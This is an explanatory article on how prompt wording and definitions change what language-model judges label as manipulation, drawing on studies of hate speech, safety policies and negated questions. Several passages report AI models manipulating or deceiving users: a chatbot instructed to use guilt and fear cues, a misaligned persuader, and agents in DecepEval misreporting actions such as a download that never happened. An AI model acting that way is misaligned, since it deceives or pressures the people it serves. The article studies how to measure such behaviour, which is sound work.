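# How prompt and definition wording changes what language-model judges label as manipulation

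## How a language model labels a message as manipulative

A language-model judge is a large language model that labels or scores text written by others, following written instructions. Researchers who study AI persuasion use such judges to measure how often a persuader (the chatbot or person who wrote the messages) uses manipulation, meaning influence that gets around a person's reasoning instead of appealing to it. A manipulation label is the judge's verdict that a message is manipulative or deceptive, or that it contains a named tactic. The flag rate is the share of messages that receive this label. One experiment can produce more than ten thousand messages, which few teams have time to read, so the published flag rate often depends on the judge.

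Two careful researchers would write different instructions for the judge. They might differ in how they define manipulation, how they word the question or which examples they include. These choices change the share of messages the judge labels manipulative, even when the messages are the same.

### From transcript to flag rate

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran a study at Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, in which members of the public in the UK, the US and India discussed a policy question with Gemini 3 Pro, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. The model argued for one side over at least five exchanges. A language-model judge then checked each of its responses for eight specific manipulative tactics, called cues, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. A response counted as manipulative if it contained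 at least one cue, and the flag rate was the share of responses in each experimental condition that counted as manipulative. Because one cue is enough, wording that loosens any of the eight checks can raise the flag rate.

The judge's prompt usually combines some or all of five parts. The wording in this table is invented for illustration.

| Part | Function | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|---|
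| Role | Sets the standpoint for the reading | "You are an impartial reviewer of political messages." |
| Definition | States what counts as manipulation | "A manipulative message tries to bypass the reader's judgement." |
| Examples | Show messages with the correct label | A message with an invented deadline, marked "yes"; a message citing a cost estimate, marked "no" |
| Question | Asks for a verdict on the new message | "Is the following message manipulative?" |
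| Answer format | Restricts the reply | "Answer yes or no only." |

Real prompts follow this pattern with variations. The templates in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) contain an instruction to use knowledge of "dark psychology", a definition under its own heading and a question about whether a dialogue contains elements of mental manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues gave their judge a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples, unlike a zero-shot prompt. Some prompts also let the judge pass doubtful cases to a human reader, which removes some borderline cases from the count.

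Many papers vary only the persuader's prompt, not the judge's. Akbulut and colleagues gave the persuader a hidden goal and either told it to use specific manipulative cues or told it not to deceive, without mentioning cues. The flag rate was 30.3% with the first prompt and 8.8% with the second. This gap measures how the persuader's instructions changed its messages, not how either rate would change if the judge were given a different definition or question. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) also varies the persuader, on a small scale. An aligned and a misaligned model argued for different answers, and a judge that did not know which model had written each text consistently rated the misaligned one as more manipulative. Detection rates varied from run to run.

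Few experiments have held a set of persuasive messages fixed while changing the wording of the judge's prompt or its definition of manipulation. The studies just described concern manipulation, but they mostly show how judges work and how well their labels match those of human readers. Most of the evidence on the effect of wording comes from other labels: offensive language and hate speech, the safety of an AI agent's actions, verdicts on moral dilemmas, and political tone and stance. The mechanism should carry over to manipulation, since the judge produces its answer in the same way whatever the label, but the size of the effect may differ.

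### Why wording can flip a label

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has already written. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, point out that a model produces a label in the same way, rather than from an internal table of classes. Rewording the prompt can change these probabilities by changing which features of the message count as evidence, how strict the criteria seem or how the model treats edge cases.

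Suppose the judge reads a message and gives "yes" a probability of 36% and "no" 44%, with the remaining 20% spread over other tokens. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) turns such a distribution into one score by dividing the probability of the positive answer by the combined probability of the two permitted answers. Here the score is 36/80, or 45%. A judge that always picks the more likely answer will label this message "no".

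The effect of wording is easiest to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". An even split has log-odds of zero. Let a new wording favour "yes" slightly, so that it adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every message (an illustrative figure). For the message at 45%:

ln(0.45 / 0.55) + 0.5 ≈ −0.20 + 0.50 = 0.30

Log-odds of 0.30 correspond to a probability of about 57%, so the label flips to "yes". The same addition moves a message that started at 5% from log-odds of −2.94 to −2.44, which is about 8%, so its label stays "no". A message that started at 95% rises to 97%.

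This rewording changes the label only for messages whose probability of "yes" started between about 38% and 50%. It has the same effect as lowering the judge's decision threshold (how strong the signs of manipulation must be for a "yes") from 50% to 38%. The more messages fall in that range, the more the flag rate rises. Many set-ups draw the answer at random according to the probabilities instead of always taking the likelier one. The first message would then get "yes" in about 57 runs out of 100 instead of 45, and the second in 8 instead of 5, so the borderline message's "yes" rate still changes most.

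Huang (2026) found this pattern in verdicts on moral dilemmas. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports over a million trials in which ten recent models judged twenty dilemmas. Each trial asked either whether the model approved of an action or whether it opposed it. Separate numerical ratings showed which way each model leaned on each dilemma. Where a model leaned strongly, both forms of the question gave the same verdict. Where it was nearly evenly split, the verdicts differed in a consistent direction, as a constant added to the log-odds would predict.

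Two other experiments had similar results, though neither used a manipulation label. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) added typing errors to French test questions but kept the instructions the same. In all six models, correct answers became wrong most often when the top two answers had been closest in probability. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judge prompts on ten general evaluation questions. One prompt generally produced less consistent verdicts, particularly on questions that were already borderline under the other prompt.

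A judge can therefore look robust merely because the test messages were easy. In Huang's data, GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off barely reacted to the form of the question, even though it was near an even split on 17 of 18 dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash also showed almost no average effect, but it was near an even split on only three dilemmas, and according to the fitted model, the flat average came from two sizeable biases in opposite directions. A set of blatant threats and plain factual statements would be a similarly weak test of a manipulation judge.

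The constant shift is a simplification, because a real rewording affects some messages more than others. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent acted safely under a written policy. They rewrote the policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent. Across four small commercial models, 18% to 43% of all verdict flips came from these equivalent rewrites on cases that were clear to human readers. Weng and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because one rewrite moved the exceptions to the front of the policy and may have made them more prominent. Without that rewrite, the range was 15% to 34%.

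This weakens the rule that most of the effect comes from borderline messages, but does not overturn it. That study counted a case as "clear" if its strict and lenient human labels agreed, but a model may still be near 50% on a case where people agree. So a researcher cannot find the fragile messages just by picking those that people disagree about. Half of the study's cases were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth in the benchmark they came from. In a more typical collection, clear cases would probably account for a larger share of the flips because there would be more of them.

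### Counting errors and agreement

Researchers evaluate a judge's labels by comparing them with labels from human readers. Suppose the readers consider 100 out of 1,000 messages manipulative. The judge flags 120 messages, including 80 of those 100.

Precision is the share of flagged messages that are manipulative, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of manipulative messages that the judge flagged, 80 of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flagged, 40 of 900, or about 4%. Even at that low rate, false positives make up a third of all flags, because harmless messages are so much more common. A looser wording tends to raise both recall and the false-positive rate. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), which tested models on naming the types of manipulation in a dialogue, shows this kind of trade-off. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning had a recall of 0.32.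 A two-stage prompt that first gathered observations about the speakers had a lower recall, 0.20, but higher precision, 0.31.

Raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is when most messages are harmless. In the example, the judge and readers agree on 94% of messages, but two labellers who flagged the same numbers of messages at random would agree on about 80%. Chance-corrected agreement divides the judge's improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement. Here that is 14 points divided by 20, or roughly 0.7. Cohen's kappa makes this correction for two sets of labels and Fleiss' kappa for three or more, while Krippendorff's alpha also handles numerical ratings. On all three, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

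A manipulation judge's measured performance depends heavily on the messages used to test it. On clear positive and negative examples with expert labels, the judge of Akbulut and colleagues had a precision of 0.928 and a recall of 0.938. They also built a harder set from responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, leaving out obvious negatives. On this set, precision was 0.699, and only 57% of the judge's labels matched those of human annotators. On a small sample of the hard cases, agreement measured by alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge, and −0.046 between experts and lay readers. Both values are close to chance, so the comparison gives little support for the judge on hard cases, where wording is most likely to change the label. Akbulut and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that the judge had captured a more stable notion of the cues than lay readers had.

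### Validity, performance, reliability and sensitivity

A judge can pass one kind of check and fail another. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, separates four criteria for this kind of work.

Validity is whether the labels capture the intended concept. A judge that flags every mention of a deadline is detecting deadlines, even if its prompt calls them manipulation. Performance is how well the judge does the task by a concrete measure, such as precision and recall against human labels. The task force wants researchers to set the acceptable level before using the tool. Reliability is agreement between repeated runs of the same judge with the same prompt and task layout. Runs can differ because the model draws its answers at random, because of small numerical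 differences in the hardware, or because the provider has updated the model. Sensitivity is how much the results change when the procedure changes in reasonable ways, including a change of model. Prompt sensitivity is the narrower case in which the prompt or task layout changes and the texts stay the same.

Researchers most easily confuse the last two, because rerunning a prompt is easy and a stable result is reassuring. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured both on 3,000 tweets that seven models labelled for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions constant and varied the layout, for example by showing the model tweets singly or in groups of six. Median chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs of one design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 with the majority label of human annotators. *JudgeSense* (2026) directly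 compared the effect of rewording with each judge's agreement with itself, for 25 judges on four evaluation tasks. Rewording lowered agreement on all four.

A judge should change its labels when a new definition changes which messages count as manipulative, but not when a paraphrase leaves the task and definition the same. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe.

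## What the prompt says manipulation is

Whoever writes a judge's prompt has to choose a definition of manipulation, and researchers do not agree on one. If the prompt contains no definition, the model falls back on whatever idea of manipulation it acquired in training. Most published definitions draw on the same six conditions:

- falsehood: the message states or implies something untrue
- intent: the speaker means to influence the listener in this way
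- concealment: the speaker hides a relevant fact or aim
- bypassing reason: the message gets around the listener's judgement
- benefit: the speaker gains from the influence
- harm: the listener or someone else loses by it

A definition that requires several of these conditions at once covers fewer messages than one that requires any single condition. Words such as "and", "or" and "deliberately" can therefore change the flag rate substantially.

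### Four definitions compared

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It need not involve falsehood, because they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. It also need not have bad consequences, because they consider undermining someone's reasoning a harm in itself.

However, the definitions of their judge's eight cues do not all include these conditions. None contains the word "deliberately". An appeal to guilt can be entirely true, since it only has to make someone feel that they have acted wrongly or are acting badly by failing to do something. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate a real danger or invent one. A false promise offers a reward that the speaker cannot guarantee and that will probably never arrive. The definition of "false urgency or scarcity" does not mention falsehood. It covers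 pressing someone to decide "by emphasising a limited timeframe", so a reminder that registration really does close on Friday might qualify.

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 4,000 film dialogues that people labelled for manipulation. It defines manipulation as using language to influence, alter or control someone's psychological state or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". This definition requires benefit to the manipulator, but not falsehood or bypassing reason. Read literally, it covers a salesperson who changes a customer's mind with an accurate price comparison and earns a commission. However, the paper's opening sentence calls manipulation "a deceptive strategy", so the paper is inconsistent about whether manipulation requires deception. One of the eleven techniques it lists, "persuasion or seduction", includes logical reasoning that makes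 people lower their defences. This is close to what Akbulut and colleagues call rational persuasion, which they contrast with manipulation.

The judges in that study were given no definition of manipulation. The basic prompt asked only whether the dialogue contained "elements of mental manipulation", because Wang and colleagues wanted broad wording of the kind an ordinary user might type. When they screened film dialogues this way with GPT-4 Turbo, they agreed with only 464 of its 1,378 positive verdicts. Some of the other 914 were probably mistakes and others may reflect a looser idea of manipulation than the researchers', but without a definition in the prompt it is hard to tell which. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* reports that, for a later dataset of 5,000 dialogues from web videos, the instructions for human annotators included the MentalManip definition.

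Psychologists define deception by what the speaker believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2004 definition by Masip and colleagues, which describes deception as a deliberate attempt, successful or not, to create or maintain "a belief that the communicator himself or herself considers false". The speaker may do this by hiding, inventing or otherwise manipulating factual or emotional information. The definition does not require the speaker to gain anything or the listener to be harmed. The statement can even be true, because someone who mistakenly believes they are telling a lie has still tried to deceive.

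Wu and colleagues adapt this definition to language models but drop its reference to emotional information. The omission could matter for chatbots, since one that claims it will be heartbroken if the user logs off falls more clearly under the original definition than under the adapted one.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act is the most demanding of the four. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* summarises it as a ban on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially influence people's behaviour and are significantly harmful. The article itself is more exact. The system must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to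 cause significant harm. A guide from the law firm CMS, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part I*, lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm.

This prohibition applies to placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it, so a judge that reads single messages can at most find evidence towards a violation. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds on its page about the article, *Prohibited practices*, that each case must be assessed in its specific situation.

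Akbulut and colleagues chose not to base their measure on the Act's harm condition because they could not ethically cause participants significant harm in an experiment. They also wanted to assess a model before its release, when researchers can observe its behaviour but not yet its consequences.

### One message, different verdicts

Suppose a public health service's chatbot writes to an adult who is undecided about a vaccine, "If you skip the vaccine and your mother falls ill, you will have to live with that." Suppose also that the mother is frail, that the vaccine lowers the risk of infecting her, that the chatbot has this information, and that the service earns nothing from vaccinations.

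| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, general definition | Disputable | Whether the warning gives a reason or only applies pressure |
| Akbulut and colleagues, guilt cue | Manipulative | Guilt about not acting is enough, even if the message is true |
| Akbulut and colleagues, fear cue | Not manipulative | The danger is real, and the message does not exaggerate it |
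| Wang and colleagues, formal definition | Not manipulative | The speaker gains nothing |
| Psychological definition quoted by Wu and colleagues | Not deceptive | The speaker has no reason to think the implied claim false |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not prohibited | Getting vaccinated is unlikely to cause the listener significant harm |

Under the DeepMind study's counting rule, one cue is enough to flag a message, so this one would count toward the flag rate. A judge given any of the last three definitions should not flag it.

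The first row is disputable because bypassing reason is the condition that depends most on the reader's judgment. A defender of the message would argue that the risk to the mother is relevant, though bluntly put. A critic would reply that the message omits the size of the risk and relies on dread to persuade. Both readings are reasonable, so two careful people could label the message differently.

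Changing one background fact at a time flips the other verdicts but not the guilt verdict. If the operator receives a fee for each vaccination, the message meets the MentalManip definition. If the chatbot has information that the vaccine does nothing to protect other people, the message suggests something the chatbot has reason to think false. The message may then count as deception, and the fear cue probably applies too. If the listener has a known severe allergy to the vaccine, significant harm becomes likely, so the condition in Article 5 is relevant.

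None of these facts appears in the message, so a judge that sees only the text has to guess them unless the prompt supplies them or tells the judge what to assume. Wu and colleagues give the example of asking models which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. One model answers "Intel" to a neutral question but "AMD" to a user who expresses loyalty to AMD, which they would call deception. Another model answers "AMD" every time and is simply mistaken. A judge that sees only the answer "AMD" cannot tell the deception from the mistake.

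### Why the difference is not noise

When two definitions produce two flag rates, it is tempting to treat the gap as measurement error, as if a better judge would make it disappear. A short calculation shows why it would not. Let T be the share of messages that really meet a definition, and let E be the judge's net error, meaning its false positives minus its false negatives, both as shares of all messages. Then the flag rate is T + E, and for two prompts A and B:

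flag rate A − flag rate B = (T_A − T_B) + (E_A − E_B)

If B is a paraphrase of A, the same messages should count as manipulation under both, so the first bracket is zero and the whole gap comes from error. If B changes the definition, the first bracket is usually not zero, and that part of the gap would remain even with a perfect judge.

In an illustrative set of 1,000 messages, 300 appeal to guilt, and 40 of those also contain a falsehood. A perfect judge would label 30% of the messages manipulative if the prompt treats guilt alone as enough, and 4% if it also requires a falsehood. Two teams using these different definitions could therefore correctly publish 30% and 4% for the same chatbot. Adding messages or repeating the runs would not remove the difference, and the average of the two figures, 17%, is not the rate under either definition.

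In practice both bracketed terms change together, because a judge may apply one definition more accurately than another. Separating them to find how much of the gap is error requires human labels made under each definition.

### "Pressures" or "urges"

All this assumes that researchers can tell a paraphrase from a definition change, which is not always easy. Changing "Does the message pressure the reader to act?" to "Does the message urge the reader to act?" changes which messages ought to count, even though the verbs look like near-synonyms. For example, "Please get vaccinated this week; here are the trial results" urges the reader to act without applying much pressure. Even "Is this message manipulative?" and "Does this message manipulate the reader?" can have different answers when an attempt fails, which is presumably why the psychological definition of deception includes the phrase "whether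 successful or not".

DeepMind's urgency cue has the same problem within a single entry. A judge given only the name, "false urgency", should not flag a genuine deadline, but a judge given only the definition reasonably could. Someone who deletes either part to shorten the prompt might therefore change the task without realizing it. Words of degree are just as easy to overlook. Changing "pressures" to "strongly pressures" keeps the same idea but raises the decision threshold, so it also counts as a definition change.

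One can test whether a rewording changes the definition by looking for a message that should count as manipulation under only one of the wordings, and by showing both wordings to human readers. If the readers change their labels, the definition has changed. If only the model changes its labels, it is reacting to the phrasing. Weng and colleagues similarly used human readers to check their rewrites of a safety policy.

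The test is inconclusive when readers disagree with each other. In the MentalManip dataset, annotators agreed only moderately on whether a dialogue was manipulative (Fleiss' kappa of 0.596), although they were all answering the same question. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to some annotators applying a stricter standard than others. Disagreement like this may hide the effect of a subtle change of verb.

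So the objection succeeds for some pairs of wordings, which remain hard to classify, but there is still a distinction between changing the definition and changing only the phrasing. Adding a requirement that the speaker must benefit changes the definition on any view, while replacing "the following message" with "the message below" does not.

### Definitions in a hate-speech prompt

The most systematic evidence on how much definitions affect a language-model judge's labels concerns hate speech, a concept contested in a similar way to manipulation. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research papers, platform rules, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them down into 14 elements, such as the target, the characteristics under attack, possible consequences and exceptions. For most elements, they wrote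 one fixed phrase, then combined these phrases into new definitions so that the definitions would differ in content but not in style.

They tested the definitions on three small open models, using 3,901 messages from each of three datasets. HateCheck contains synthetic test cases, Learning from the Worst contains deliberately difficult examples, and Measuring Hate Speech contains real social media posts. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the hateful and the harmless messages. The last column shows the best of the 17 assembled definitions for each model and dataset. These were chosen after the results were known, so the column overstates how well that approach works.

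| Dataset | Model | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best assembled definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | Llama 3 | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| HateCheck | Mistral | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| HateCheck | Flan-T5 | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Learning from the Worst | Llama 3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Mistral | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Learning from the Worst | Flan-T5 | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
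| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3 | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Flan-T5 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

In five of the nine rows, the dataset's own definition did worse than no definition, even though it should fit that dataset's labels most closely. The largest drop was for Llama 3 on HateCheck, possibly because the model had seen HateCheck during training, as Melis and colleagues suspect. With the definitions, Mistral did worse on all three datasets, while Flan-T5 did better on all three.

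For a flag rate, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than its overall score. Llama 3 already tended to label harmless messages hateful. With a definition in the prompt, it did so more often but missed fewer hateful ones. Mistral tended to miss hateful messages, and a definition reduced its false positives. Adding a definition can therefore raise one judge's flag rate and lower another's, so a researcher can't assume which way it will shift a given model without testing it.

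Individual clauses had more predictable effects. One clause excluded attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions from hate speech. Adding it to a definition that already covered implicit hate cut Mistral's errors on misleading but harmless HateCheck cases from 28% to 26%, but raised its errors on hateful messages with disguised spelling from 20% to 24%. A manipulation prompt with an exception for honest emotional appeals might involve a similar tradeoff, though nobody appears to have measured it.

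Some mistakes seemed to have little to do with the definition. Llama 3, the best model on this dataset, misclassified about 94% of the messages that quote hate speech to condemn it. Melis and colleagues take this as a sign that models still react to particular words and sentence patterns. For a manipulation judge, the equivalent message would be one that quotes a guilt trip to warn the reader about it.

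The experiment also bears on how to tell a paraphrase from a change of definition. Melis and colleagues say that the Measuring Hate Speech definition has the same elements as their own basic definition but words them differently. Yet Llama 3 scored 74.2 with the first and 70.7 with the second. That 3.5-point gap is slightly larger than Llama 3's biggest gain on this dataset from expanding the elements of the basic definition, which was 3.3 points. This suggests that phrasing can matter as much as content. But the two definitions may not be equivalent, because the paper's appendix codes the dataset's definition as also covering people who are only thought to belong to the group, which the basic definition does not mention. If the people who built the taxonomy can describe the same pair of definitions in two ways, other researchers will also struggle with such cases.

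A third option is to let a model write the definition. Melis and colleagues collected definitions from ChatGPT and Gemini for their taxonomy but did not try either as a prompt, so they did not test whether a model-written definition works better or worse than a researcher's. They coded ChatGPT's definition as containing eight of the 14 elements and Gemini's as containing ten, while none of the other 18 had more than six. A researcher who asks a chatbot for a definition of manipulation may get conditions they would not have chosen.

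All these scores compare the judge's answers with one fixed set of human labels per dataset, so they show which prompt best reproduces those labels. They do not show whether the model follows the definition, because a model that ignored the prompt would also score well if it already classified hate speech as the annotators did.

### When the judge ignores the definition

A direct way to test whether a judge follows its criterion is to reverse the criterion and see whether the verdict changes. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their judge decided whether a chatbot's medical answer met a criterion written by clinicians, for example that it should name a suitable drug and the correct starting dose, rather than whether the answer was manipulative.

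The researchers sampled 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a collection of health questions with criteria for judging the answers, and took answers from two models, Gemma and Llama. A third model, Mistral-7B, rewrote each criterion to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, assessed each answer under both versions and reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's answers and 32.2% for Llama's.

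In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and reversed the answer, having Mistral-7B write one answer to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge gave the two answers the expected opposite verdicts 37.7% of the time. In a separate test, a classifier trained only on the text of the criteria predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This suggests that some verdicts came from the criteria's wording, but it could also be because some criteria are harder to meet, which is why they ran the reversal experiments.

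The reversal figures probably overstate the failure, because a verdict should flip every time only if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one. The exact negation of "names the correct dose" is "does not name the correct dose". If the new criterion is instead "names an incorrect dose", an answer that mentions no dose fails both the old and new criteria, and a judge is right to return "fail" twice. Mistral-7B may have written many pairs of criteria that were not exact negations, and it may also have written answers that did not follow its instructions. The experiment also used only one small judge. The safety judges in the study by Weng and colleagues did change many verdicts when given a more lenient policy, so at least some judges' verdicts depend on the criterion.

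Even with these reservations, the result is a reason not to treat every stable flag rate as evidence that a judge is robust. If a team replaces "tries to influence the reader" with "deceives the reader for profit" and the flag rate hardly changes, the judge may be applying its own definition of manipulation and largely ignoring the prompt. Such a judge would also do well on a test that used only paraphrases.

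Judges can agree much better with human readers when the prompt supplies the facts that decide the verdict. In *DecepEval*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents deceive while working, using 1,532 pairs of tasks from 28 professional settings. Each pair had a neutral version and a version with an added temptation, such as a deadline with a penalty. Their formal definition refers to goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the actual situation, but in practice the judge decided a narrower question, which was whether the agent's words or actions misrepresented something the task had made known to the agent. If a tool reports that a file does not exist and the agent then claims to have downloaded it, the judge can compare the claim with the record without guessing at motives, benefit or harm.

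The judge was Claude Fable 5, which worked from a shared rubric. Xu and colleagues had five volunteers assess each of 100 randomly drawn cases, and the judge agreed with the combined human verdict in 97% of them. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 92% to 99%, and the figure is not corrected for chance agreement.

The contrast with the medical judge does not isolate the effect of the definition, because Claude Fable 5 is far more capable than Qwen2.5-7B, and matching human verdicts under one definition is a different test from responding to a reversed one. The 97% figure also does not apply to appeals to guilt, where there is no record to check whether the message bypasses the reader's judgement. The few disagreements in DecepEval were mainly about implicit concealment, where an agent misleads by leaving something out. The judge flagged subtle cases of this more readily than the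 volunteers did.

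## Rewording the question without changing its meaning

Experiments on other labels, of which toxicity and offensiveness are the closest to manipulation, show that rewording a question often changes a judge's labels even when the meaning stays the same. Two teams using the same definition of manipulation would therefore often get different labels if one asked whether a message is manipulative and the other asked whether it is non-manipulative, or if only one added a sentence about what the labels are for. How many labels change depends on the judge and on the kind of rewording.

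### Plain paraphrase

The broadest test is *JudgeSense*, in which 25 judges labelled 880 items from datasets that already had human labels. Each judge saw every item under two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. One factuality pair, for instance, asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and whether it was "accurate". To allow for variation between runs, the researchers also ran the same instruction twice and measured the difference:

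effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between repeat runs

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same factuality verdict on every item when given the same instruction again, and on 95.6% of items when the wording changed, a drop of 4.4 percentage points. The table shows the average drop across judges with at least 90% self-agreement.

| Task | What the judge decides | Answer | Agreement lost to rewording |
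|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | A or B | 3.4 points |
| Coherence | How well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |

Factuality is closest in form to a yes-or-no question about manipulation. Individual judges lost between 1.2 points (Gemma 4 31B, among others) and 14 points (Magistral Small) on it. Coherence lost the most, largely because a five-point scale leaves more room for small shifts. When the researchers merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. After they corrected for the fact that models from one company tend to resemble each other, only factuality and coherence clearly lost more than 2 points, which they had set as the smallest loss of practical interest.

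Subtracting a judge's agreement between wordings from its agreement with itself can make a noisy judge look robust to rewording. The researchers also ran Haiku through an agent harness (software that manages a model's work on longer tasks), which sent it the items in batches of fifty. On coherence, Haiku's agreement with itself fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and its agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56%. The measured effect of rewording therefore shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the labels had become less dependable.

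A more basic weakness is that no person or independent model confirmed that the paired instructions in *JudgeSense* call for the same judgment. The researchers checked only formal properties, such as whether both instructions allow the same set of answers. If some judges treat "accurate" as a stricter standard than "factually correct", part of the loss comes from a change in definition.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, but the same doubt applies more strongly to their result. They gave five models an original judge prompt and four paraphrases written by Claude 3 Opus, on tasks such as rating dialogue and checking answers against a source. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.40 across the five wordings, compared with 0.89 across five runs of an unchanged prompt. On yes-or-no questions about whether a chatbot's response was understandable,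 it averaged only 0.31 across the wordings.

One wording of that question asked whether the response was "understandable", and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy sentence can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a careful reader might answer the two differently. When people rated whether pairs of these prompts required the same task, the average score was 76 out of 100, which is high but well short of full equivalence. Some of the drop in agreement therefore probably comes from real differences in meaning between the prompts.

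Subasic and colleagues used a standard language model to measure how close their prompts were in meaning, and the similarity scores were all between 0.92 and 0.95. Agreement between the resulting labels ranged from 0 to 0.7 and had almost no relation to similarity. A high automatic similarity score therefore can't replace checking for a message that only one wording should flag.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a smaller test of two prompts. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of answers to ten questions, 20 times under each prompt. The majority verdict changed between prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. But besides paraphrasing the first prompt, the second told the judge to work step by step, which may change how it reaches a verdict.

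Chance probably accounts for some of those five changes. The same study estimates that a majority of 20 runs differs from the judge's long-run verdict about 3% of the time. Two such majorities would disagree in roughly 6% of cases, or about one in 20, even if the prompts were identical. The study also used answers of similar quality, where verdicts change most easily, so the rate for an ordinary set of messages should be below a quarter.

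Weng and colleagues controlled meaning most tightly, with annotators checking the rewritten safety policies on six points, including scope, exceptions and implied threshold. Equivalent rewrites still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the changes from rerunning the same prompt. Moving the exceptions had the largest effect in three of the four small models. Careful paraphrasing thus seems to shift many judges' results by several percentage points, while the much larger figures come from looser rewordings, wider scales or especially close cases.

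### Asking the question in the negative

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, asked 14 judges each question in a positive and a negative form. For toxicity, they asked whether a text was "toxic" and whether it was "non-toxic". The other tasks were to decide whether an answer was truthful, whether a sentence was grammatical, and whether a chatbot's response gave usable help towards a prohibited goal (jailbreak detection). They used 300 items for jailbreak detection and 1,000 for each of the other tasks. The judges reasoned step by step and gave a one-sentence rationale before answering yes or no.

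A consistent judge gives opposite answers to the two forms, so inconsistency is the share of texts that get "yes" to both or "no" to both. Hwang and colleagues also measured how far each judge leans towards "yes" or "no" by subtracting 50% from its overall share of "yes" answers. They used 50% because a consistent judge says "yes" exactly half the time across the two forms, however many of the texts are toxic. The table shows eight of the judges.

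| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average inconsistency | Lean towards "yes" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.7% | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.8% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.3% | 11.0% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 7.0% | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.9% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 41.1% | 7.4% | 22.6% | 23.7% | +2.2 |
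| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.4% | −3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.5% | −18.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.3% | +0.2 |

Random variation between runs explains little of the change in verdicts when the question is reworded, at least for GPT-5-mini. When Hwang and colleagues ran it three times on an unchanged prompt, its verdicts disagreed only 0.8% of the time.

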